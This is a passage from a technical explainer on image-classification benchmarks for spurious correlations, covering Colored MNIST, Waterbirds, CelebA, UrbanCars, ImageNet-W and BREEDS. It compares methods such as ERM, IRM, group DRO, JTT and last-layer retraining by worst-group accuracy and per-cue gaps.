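Holding out a training environment to choose settings does not help, because colour predicts the label well in both environments. When settings are chosen using test images, IRM beats ERM by 35 points, so IRM can produce a model that relies mainly on the digit. However, ERM also gains 20 points just from choosing settings this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without test data.

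The difficulty also affects methods other than IRM. Galstyan and colleagues developed a different method and tested it with familiar colours, new colours, and familiar colours on the wrong digits. When they chose a model by its accuracy on familiar colours, it scored 100% on familiar colours, 80% on new colours and 34% on the wrongly matched ones. When they chose by accuracy on new colours, the model scored about 96% on all three tests.

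DomainBed scores also need care because they are often averages over three tests, each holding out a different environment. ERM's average was 52.0% with settings chosen on training environments, which combines 10.0% in the reversed environment with about 73% in each of the others. When the reversed environment is part of the training data, colour predicts the label correctly only about half the time, so ERM learns to use the digit. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that DomainBed's experimental settings are completely different from the original settings.

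### From coloured digits to photographs

Researchers know that the digit is the stable cue and that it allows 75% accuracy, so they can interpret a score on reversed colours directly. A score near 75% shows that a method ignored colour, a stronger cue whose reliability varied between the training environments. It provides almost no evidence about performance on natural images, where an animal's shape usually predicts its label far more than 75% of the time and environments rarely differ in only one feature.

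Arjovsky and colleagues recognise part of this difference in an imagined dialogue at the end of their paper. They suggest that when people label pictures by looking at them, the link between picture and label is often stable, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expect IRM to be more useful when the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy used to label an X-ray.

Results on more natural images support this caution. In Ramé and colleagues' DomainBed results, with settings chosen on test environments, IRM averaged 67.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST and ERM 57.8%. But IRM did worse than ERM on all five collections of photographs and other pictures, by about 2 points on PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and 13 points on the larger DomainNet. Ramé and colleagues call Colored MNIST a proof of concept, although their own method did well on it with settings that earlier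 researchers had tuned for IRM.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use Colored MNIST to check how a method works before turning to harder data. *Stable Single-Pixel Contrastive Learning for Semantic and Geometric Tasks* (2025) uses it to test whether image features encode colour, and finds that the answer depends on how the training loss balances two terms. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* rotates the coloured digits by an angle that differs between environments, and uses the resulting dataset only as a diagnostic.

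Some tests called Colored MNIST are built differently from the original. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses six training environments and reverses the link between colour and label in the test. It also changes which digits are common under each label, so its scores cannot be compared with those on the original dataset.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, train a classifier against an adversary that searches for harmful shifts consistent with the training data. They report 76.0% accuracy in the reversed environment, with settings chosen only on training environments. This is slightly above the 75% expected from the digit alone, but chance could explain the difference. The 14 earlier methods in their comparison, including ERM and IRM, scored between 9.8% and 10.5%.

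They also measured how one setting, which ranges from 1 to 128, affected error in the test environment. The method worked at values up to about 113 and failed above that. They used small to moderate values for the main result. This choice draws on some information from the test environment, but that probably made little difference because so many values worked.

The 66-point advantage over ERM did not carry over to more natural images. On PACS, the new method averaged 84.6% and ERM 85.5%. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, it averaged 69.3%, only 0.6 points more than the best earlier method.

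## Waterbirds and CelebA: accuracy on the worst group

Waterbirds, like Colored MNIST, has a misleading cue in its training data, but it uses photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset and a training method for such data in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men.

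### How Waterbirds is made

The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photos that includes an outline of each bird. The construction has three steps:

1. Label each bird by its species. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, are waterbirds. All other species are landbirds.
2. Cut the bird out of its photo along the outline.
3. Paste it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scene photos. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

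In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The set therefore has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water.

In the validation set (1,199 images) and the test set (5,794 images), half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, which makes scores for the rare combinations more precise. The test set has about 640 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 60% on them has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. With the training proportions, there would be only about 64, and the error would be about 6 points.

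### CelebA's groups come from annotations

CelebA's photos are unedited. Sagawa and colleagues used its existing annotations to group the portraits by hair colour (blond or dark), which the model has to predict, and by gender, the incidental attribute. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. That share is close to the 1.2% for waterbirds on land, but the group has about 25 times as many images.

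CelebA's test set has only about 180 blond men, judging by the sampling errors that Sagawa and colleagues give. Researchers can't create more of them to balance the test set, as they can in Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

Researchers also can't change a person's gender in a CelebA photo and keep everything else the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes an attempt to do this with an image-editing model. Automatic checks found that 11 of 33 edits had also changed the person's hair colour or identity. A low score on blond men therefore shows that a model fails on that group, but not whether it relies on beards, hair length, clothing or something else.

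### Why the average hides the failure

Each combination of label and incidental attribute forms a group, so both benchmarks have four. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over g of P( f(x) = y | group g )

The average accuracy weights each group by its share α of the training set:

average accuracy = Σ α(g) · P( f(x) = y | group g )

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues calculate the average this way even though the test set has different proportions. The table compares two simple rules with a ResNet-50 that *Peel, Don't Whack* trained with ERM (accuracy in percent):

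| Rule or model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Bird only, without mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 with ERM | 99.7 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 74.1 |

A rule that uses only the background averages 95% accuracy but is always wrong on two of the groups. The network averages 98.0% accuracy but misclassifies about a quarter of waterbirds on land.

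Background only partly explains that low score. The network is also less accurate on waterbirds on water than on landbirds on land. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, which probably makes "landbird" the default answer in doubtful cases. Comparing accuracy on the same kind of bird across both backgrounds, much as ImageNet-9's background gap does, better measures the effect of background. Accuracy is 13.7 points lower for landbirds and 21.8 points lower for waterbirds on the unusual background.

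### Group distributionally robust optimisation

ERM gives every training image the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)), summing over the n_g training images in group g

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 on birds with matching backgrounds and 2 on the others, while a second model has a loss of 0.3 on every group. The first model is better under ERM because its average loss is about 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the second. The second is better under group DRO because its worst-group loss is 0.3, compared with 2 for the first.

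Earlier versions of the method always trained on the group that currently had the highest loss, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight. When the program processes an image, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses gradually gain influence, and training takes about as long as it does with ERM.

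The method needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already know which attribute is misleading. The trained model makes predictions without group labels.

The choice of attribute doesn't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related annotation, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

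### Why regularisation mattered

The first results, now mainly of historical interest, come from ResNet-50 networks with pretrained weights. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
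| Strong weight penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

Regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. With standard regularisation, the networks fitted almost every training image, including those in the smallest groups. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, had almost nothing left to improve. The networks had probably memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

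Sagawa and colleagues tried two remedies. They either penalized large weights at up to 10,000 times the usual strength or stopped after one pass through the training data instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA. Neither the ERM nor the group DRO network could then fit all the training data, so the training objective determined which errors remained. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy in training was only 35.7% for ERM, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. This is why the same change made ERM much worse and group DRO better.

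"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO does not improve worst-group accuracy when a network fits its training data perfectly. Its CelebA results support this, but on Waterbirds, with standard regularisation, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than ERM's.

Small groups can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, group DRO's gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so that training would weight small groups more heavily. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

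Drawing training images equally often from every group is simpler than group DRO and gives much of the same benefit. With settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling also needs group labels. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from using those labels to rebalance the data, and a smaller part came from focusing on the worst group.

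### Training without group labels

Labelling every training image by group takes a lot of work, and it is impossible if nobody has identified the misleading attribute. Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method, uses a model's mistakes instead of group labels. It trains a first model briefly, finds the training images that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with much more weight on those images. If the first model relies on the background, most of its mistakes should be birds on unusual backgrounds.

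Mistakes do reveal the rare groups on Waterbirds. *Peel, Don't Whack* collected the validation images that an ERM model misclassified or was least sure about. Among these, 93% of landbirds were on water and 64% of waterbirds were on land, compared with 50% for each in the whole validation set. The signal was weaker on CelebA, where men made up only 27% of the hardest blond portraits, so giving those portraits more weight would mostly emphasise women.

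Researchers still use a validation set with group labels to choose JTT's settings and decide when to stop training.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a list of features h₁, h₂ and so on. Its last layer then computes a weighted sum for each label:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from 2023, keeps the features of an ordinary ERM model and refits only the last layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 89.9% on CelebA. Since the features did not change, they must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the bird or the hair colour, but the original last layer gave too much weight to the misleading features.

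Another experiment in the same paper compares retraining the last layer with retraining the whole network, both on birds pasted onto random backgrounds. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 87.7%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 94.0%. By this measure, retraining the last layer achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement, and the rest requires better features.

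This probably depends on pretraining, since the networks had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. *Peel, Don't Whack* also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photos with several planted cues, all of them more reliable than the animal's appearance was for that network. Retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network, because the network had not learned useful features of the animals.

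### Scores in 2026

*Peel, Don't Whack* compares these methods using the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and averages most results over three runs. Accuracy is in percent:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 98.0 | 74.1 | 95.6 | 44.8 |
| JTT | Validation | 95.8 | 80.6 | 88.9 | 49.8 |
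| ShortcutProbe | None | 94.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 96.5 | 86.3 | 92.6 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation | 93.8 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Random backgrounds (PEEL) | None | 97.9 | 94.0 | – | – |

ShortcutProbe searches a model's features for likely shortcuts and retrains the last layer to rely on them less. PEEL, the paper's own method, tests which edits change a model's answers and then trains on edited images. On Waterbirds, PEEL uses the original bird outlines and the same four kinds of scene, which most photo collections don't have. It can't run on CelebA in this form because no exact edit for gender exists.

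The JTT scores are probably too low. JTT's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7%, but the 2026 comparison lacked the resources to run the full training schedule. It also did not tune the settings of any of the earlier methods.

ERM's score also rose from 60.0% in 2019 to 74.1% here, without any special method for rare groups. The original runs used no augmentation, while the newer ones added random crops and mirror images and used a different training schedule. A new method's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with an ERM score from the same setup.

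Models not trained on these datasets can also do fairly well. A CLIP model scored 71.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 80.6% on the worst group in CelebA. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a much higher 83.6% for CLIP on Waterbirds, so results from different CLIP models and prompts are not interchangeable.

A model can have a higher worst-group score and still rely on the misleading cue. On Waterbirds, changing the background altered 13.1% of answers from the ERM model, 8.4% from the model with a retrained last layer, and 1.5% from the model trained on random backgrounds. The last two models differ by less than 2 points in worst-group accuracy, but the one with the retrained layer is much more sensitive to the background.

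The worst group can also change. After last-layer retraining on CelebA, accuracy on blond men rose to 91.7%, and dark-haired women became the worst group at 89.9%. The test set has only about 180 blond men, so small differences between the best methods may be due to chance.

### Pasting and scenery

Every bird in Waterbirds is cut out and pasted onto a background, so a classifier can't infer the label from the pasting alone. But bits of the original background left around the birds' edges could affect some groups more than others, as in ImageNet-9.

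As a check, *Peel, Don't Whack* replaced each bird's background with another scene of the same type, using images that an ERM model classified with high confidence. The score for the correct label relative to the other label fell by about 1.9 units on average, compared with 8.8 for a scene of the opposite type. The type of scenery therefore matters much more than replacing it. However, both edits involve pasting, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do on natural photos of the same birds.

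The backgrounds also show only oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest, so a model that does well on all four groups may still fail on a bird in another setting, such as a gull in a car park.

### The small minority group and the balanced validation set

The 56 training images of waterbirds on land cover about 45 species, or little more than one image per species. A method's score can depend heavily on which birds those images show.

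The validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to compare methods with stable settings, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed one. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

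Last-layer retraining benefits most, because it uses the validation images for training as well as tuning. The balanced validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so some of the method's success on Waterbirds may come from this extra data. Extra data can't explain its success on CelebA, whose validation set isn't balanced and probably has fewer than 200 blond men, far fewer than the training set.

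### Landbirds with the wrong label

*Peel, Don't Whack* reports an error in the script that labels the birds. The script checks whether a species name contains a waterbird name such as "Tern". "Western" contains those letters, so the script labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, as waterbirds.

At CUB's average of 59 photos per species, this affects about 120 images, or nearly 5% of those labelled as waterbirds. A model that correctly classified all of these images as landbirds could score only about 95% on waterbirds on land. The training set contains the same wrong labels, so a model may instead learn to call these two species waterbirds.

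The error matters little when a model scores 60%, but it could matter a lot for the highest-scoring models. The model trained on random backgrounds correctly classified about 99% of landbirds and 94% of waterbirds, whatever the background. Mislabelled birds could account for much of the remaining error on waterbirds.

*Peel, Don't Whack* uses corrected labels only in Waterbirds-2S, a variant that adds a watermark as a second misleading cue. On this variant, ERM scored 66.5% on the worst group and PEEL scored 98.2%. These results don't show how much the correction alone changes scores, because the variant also adds the watermark and defines its groups differently. The paper's scores on the standard Waterbirds dataset use the original files, which contain the error.

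### Changes within the minority group

Group DRO prepares a model for changes in how common each group is. It assumes that the training images in each group are typical of that group, which is risky for waterbirds on land, since there are only 56 of those images. If most of these birds were ducks in training and gulls in testing, the task would change even though the group was still called "waterbirds on land".

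Jo and colleagues extend group DRO to cover such changes. For each training image, their method considers all nearby points in the network's feature space and trains on the one with the highest loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of the average over images i in g of [ max L(yᵢ, h(z′)) over ‖z′ − zᵢ‖ ≤ ε/√n_g ]

Here zᵢ is the list of features for image i, h is the last layer, and ε sets how much change the method allows for. Smaller groups get a larger allowance. On Waterbirds, the allowance for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. The C/√n_g term that Sagawa and colleagues added also favours small groups, but it only changes how much weight each group gets in training. The newer method also prepares the model for features that are missing from the training images.

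To test this, Jo and colleagues re-divided the existing images between training and testing so that the minority group's test images differed from its training images, without adding noise or new kinds of image. Existing robust methods consistently failed, while the new method performed well. Because the researchers designed the test for the weakness their method addresses, the results are stronger evidence of a problem with the standard benchmarks than of how the method would handle other changes.

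## UrbanCars and Waterbirds-2S: several misleading cues at once

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST each contain one misleading cue in the training data. Real photos usually contain several. A method that stops a network from using the background may make it rely more on another cue, and a benchmark that tracks only the background would still count the method as a success.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built two benchmarks to study it. UrbanCars adds two cues to its training images, and ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet photos.

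### Building UrbanCars

The UrbanCars task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto the centre of a street scene or a country road. They also pasted a smaller object to the right of the car, either an animal (a cow, horse or sheep) or street furniture such as a fire hydrant or stop sign.

In the UrbanCars training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of images (0.95 × 0.95), only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images. The test set has 1,000 images, with 125 for each of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Urban and country cars are equally common, so class imbalance doesn't affect the scores, whereas it does on Waterbirds.

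The car labels are slightly inconsistent. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists an Aston Martin convertible as a country car and the coupé version as an urban one. This affects only one of 196 car models.

### A gap for each cue

The worst group on UrbanCars is usually one where both cues mislead, so worst-group accuracy doesn't show which cue a model relies on. Li and colleagues instead report three gaps, for images with an uncommon background, an uncommon object, or both:

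gap = accuracy on those images − in-distribution accuracy

In-distribution accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training set. The table shows some of the original ResNet-50 results, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
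| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The effect is clearest with Group DRO. When it is given labels only for the background, it nearly closes the background gap but more than doubles the object gap. The reverse happens when it is given labels only for the object. Someone who knew about only one of the cues would think the method had worked.

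JTT, which retrains on a first model's mistakes, has a similar problem because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one epoch (a pass through the data), the ERM model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes mostly revealed the background cue. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and JTT then reduced the object gap but widened the background gap.

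Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a separate last layer for each type of edited image, then weights the layers' predictions by the type of change it detects. It had the smallest combined gap of the methods that used no cue labels. However, it requires knowing which cues to edit, and on UrbanCars it also uses the outlines of the car and the object.

The effect also appears in newer runs in *Peel, Don't Whack*, where JTT reduced the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2 but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Training on images with both cues randomised left no gap larger than 2.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. That method swaps the background and the object exactly, which is possible only because UrbanCars images are stored in layers or can be rebuilt that way.

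Published worst-group scores on UrbanCars may not be comparable. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) gives 28.4% for ERM, which equals 97.6 minus 69.2 in the table above. The 28.4% therefore seems to be an average over urban and country cars when both cues mislead. The same average for the 2026 ERM model is 37.1%, but its worst single group scored 20.0%.

### ImageNet-W and the carton watermark

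Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training photos of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their staff. None of the carton photos in the validation set have it. To test whether models use this cue, the researchers built ImageNet-W by adding a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation photo.

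The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7 points.

The rise on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop, because a watermark also hides part of the picture. The size of the drop also depends on the text. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 lost 26.6 points with the chosen text but only 6.1 with the Chinese numbers one to six and 6.4 with the English word "shortcut". The researchers chose their text partly because it had a large effect.

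ImageNet has only 50 validation photos of cartons, so the evidence is weaker for models whose carton accuracy changed less. CLIP's rose by 12 points, or six photos. Li and colleagues also report that many training methods reduce one ImageNet shortcut while strengthening another, but some of these increases amount to one to three carton photos. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence of this effect.

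*SwordBench* adapts ImageNet-W by using class names, such as "church", as watermarks. Some of these words sharply reduced accuracy for CLIP and SigLIP, but DINOv2 was robust to them. The paper suggests that this is because DINOv2 learned from images alone.

### An additive rule

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a simplified linear model. Each input has one core feature and several misleading cues, and each of these agrees with the label with a fixed probability u. Given the label, they vary independently. The best classifier then gives each one a strength equal to its log-odds:

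s = ln( u / (1 − u) )

A cue that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, and one that is right half the time has a strength of 0. A cue is "aligned" if it points to the correct label and "flipped" if it points to the wrong one. For inputs whose core feature is correct, the classifier's margin is

margin = core strength + strengths of aligned cues − strengths of flipped cues

The answer is right if the margin is positive. Training on images in which a cue varies at random removes that cue from the sum, because the cue no longer predicts the label.

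Suppose the bird has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and a watermark 1. The table shows the margin for each group, depending on which cues training has randomised:

| Flipped at test | Neither randomised | Watermark randomised | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Watermark | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

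When only the background is flipped, the original model answers correctly with a margin of 0.5, because the bird and the watermark together outweigh the background. Randomising the watermark removes its contribution, so the margin falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes wrong. The worst-case margin still improves, from −1.5 to −0.5.

This holds in general for the linear model. In the worst case every remaining cue is flipped, so removing any cue raises the lowest margin, though not always enough to make the answer right. Some cues can remain if the core is stronger than all of them combined. In the example, randomising the background alone leaves two margins at exactly 0, which counts as an error. Randomising the background would be enough if the watermark's strength were 0.9.

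Group DRO shows the same pattern on UrbanCars. When it was trained with background labels only, the object gap widened from 11.2 to 26.9 points, but the combined gap narrowed from 69.2 to 56.5.

### Four cues on cats and dogs

*Peel, Don't Whack* tests the rule on neural networks by adding four cues to small photos of cats and dogs: a black or white corner patch, a red or blue tint, a coloured border and a faint striped pattern. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time in training. The program can add any combination of cues to every test photo, so all 16 groups contain the same animals.

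An ERM network trained from scratch scored 99.2% on photos that kept the training correlations and 0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1% with one cue randomised, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three, but 70.9% with all four. One remaining cue was usually enough to mislead the network because the animals were a weaker signal than any single cue.

The experiment measured how each group's accuracy changed when training randomised one more cue. Of the 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the direction the rule predicts. When the newly randomised cue had been aligned and a flipped cue remained, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

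One failed prediction was that randomising an aligned cue makes no difference once training has randomised all of a group's flipped cues. Accuracy in these cases fell by 8.5 points on average. The rule depends on the core feature pointing to the right label, but the network couldn't recognise the animal in some photos and had classified them correctly because of the aligned cues. For the same reason, randomising all four cues lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 73.0% on photos with the training correlations.

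In a version with eight cues, changing one cue at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed answers therefore missed all eight misleading cues in three of five runs. Measuring changes in the network's score revealed all eight.

### Waterbirds-2S

Waterbirds-2S applies the same idea to larger photographs. It uses the birds and types of scenery from Waterbirds and adds a semi-transparent watermark, "© PHOTOSTOCK", at a random position. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time and the presence or absence of the watermark matches it 90% of the time. All 5,794 test birds appear in each of the four combinations of aligned and flipped cues, so differences between groups can't come from different birds.

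These are the results for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 (accuracy in percent):

| Randomised in training | Neither cue flipped | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ERM) | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on flipped backgrounds by 5.7 points, and randomising the background lowered accuracy on flipped watermarks by 3.8 points. Worst-group accuracy rose at every step. Two versions of a CLIP model, one fully fine-tuned and one with only a new last layer, also changed in the predicted directions.

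The rule predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. Based on the average strengths measured in the ERM network, the bird should outweigh both cues together, so the network should have classified every group correctly from the start. The errors come from individual photos in which the bird is a weaker signal than average. The linear model also assumes that cues act independently and that their strengths add up, which may not hold in a deep network.

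The scores are hard to interpret for two other reasons. The watermark was made more visible until an ERM model clearly relied on it, so the results don't show how often watermarks mislead models in practice. Each group also combines both kinds of bird, and 78.9% are landbirds, so a model that always answered "landbird" would score 78.9% on every group, well above ERM's worst-group accuracy of 66.5%.

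### When a bad edit passes the check

Training on edited images works only if the edits leave the object unchanged. An automatic checker, often a vision-language model, may accept an edit that turned a duck into a sparrow. If that image keeps the label "waterbird", training on it pushes the network to rely less on the bird when it predicts the label.

The linear model gives the largest share δ* of such edits that training can tolerate before the worst group fails:

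δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), with σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^−R)

Here p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, and R is the total strength of the cues that training hasn't randomised. If the bird always agrees with the label (p = 1) and the watermark is the only cue not yet randomised, σ(R) is 0.9 and the limit is 10%. At that limit, the bird agrees with the label in 90% of training images, the same as the watermark. If every cue has been randomised, the limit is 50%.

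*Peel, Don't Whack* tested this on Waterbirds-2S by deliberately replacing some birds with the other kind while keeping their labels. With only the background randomised, making 5% of the edits bad in this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both cues randomised, 5% bad edits lowered it only from 98.2% to 96.8%, but at 20% the model classified every bird as a landbird.

Training therefore failed well before the predicted limits. A corrected formula that accounts for the shortage of waterbirds gives limits of about 3% and 21%, which fit the results, but this formula was derived after the original predictions had failed. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually with no clear threshold.

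Part of the damage came from the training method, which also penalises a network for making different predictions for an image and its edited copy. If the edit changed the bird, the predictions should differ. With both cues randomised and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it.

As a safeguard, *Peel, Don't Whack* inspects a sample of 50 accepted edits of each type and rejects the type if too many are bad. Without this step, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-2S fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. But even if all 50 are good, the true rate of bad edits could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which would be too high with only one cue randomised. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take 99 edits with no bad ones.

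These experiments used exact edits and simulated the checker's mistakes, but generative editors are less reliable. In a trial of the editor InstructPix2Pix, the checker accepted 40% of the edits to Waterbirds images, and 64% of those had altered the bird's pixels. Not every altered bird would have become the wrong kind, but the checker missed many changes. Older models also made many errors when judging edits. In *EditInspector* (2025), GPT-4o scored 65.7% at detecting visual flaws left by editing, the best result among the models compared.

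Limiting the editor to the area outside the bird or car almost eliminated damage to the object, but many edits then failed to change the misleading cue. Across Waterbirds-2S, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the type of background, though some were meant to change something else. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires each edit to change enough pixels inside the target area and few outside it. This check can catch an edit that did nothing or redrew the wrong object, but an edit that replaced one lake with another could still pass.

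Because the generated edits were weaker, training on them helped less than training on exact swaps. On UrbanCars, training on generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact swaps.

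## BREEDS: unseen kinds of a familiar class

BREEDS tests models on unseen kinds of a familiar class, such as Dalmatians for a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers. Waterbirds and UrbanCars instead put familiar objects among misleading cues. Santurkar and colleagues don't edit the images in BREEDS, so traces of pasting can't explain a drop in accuracy. But the benchmark depends on grouping ImageNet's narrow classes into sensible broad ones, called superclasses.

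### Repairing the WordNet hierarchy

ImageNet's classes already have a hierarchy, which comes from WordNet. But WordNet organises the meanings of words, not the appearance of objects, and this causes three problems:

- Some groups are abstract. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings" but look nothing alike.
- Its depth is uneven. The branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the branch under "cat", so a class's depth is a poor guide to how specific it is.
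- A class can have several parents, which makes superclasses overlap. When earlier researchers grouped the classes automatically, "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common.

Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract entries and gave the classes below them new parents. They removed redundant levels and inserted placeholder levels, so that entries at the same depth would be about equally specific. "Dog", for example, is now at the same depth as "cat" and "flower". They left out ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. Every remaining entry has a single parent, so superclasses at the same depth can't overlap.

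Some odd groupings remain. In the finished tasks, "footwear" includes knee pads and "ball" includes a punching bag.

### The four tasks

To build a task, a program takes the superclasses at a chosen depth, draws the same number of kinds from each, and randomly assigns half of them to the source and half to the target.

| Task | Superclasses | Kinds per superclass | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
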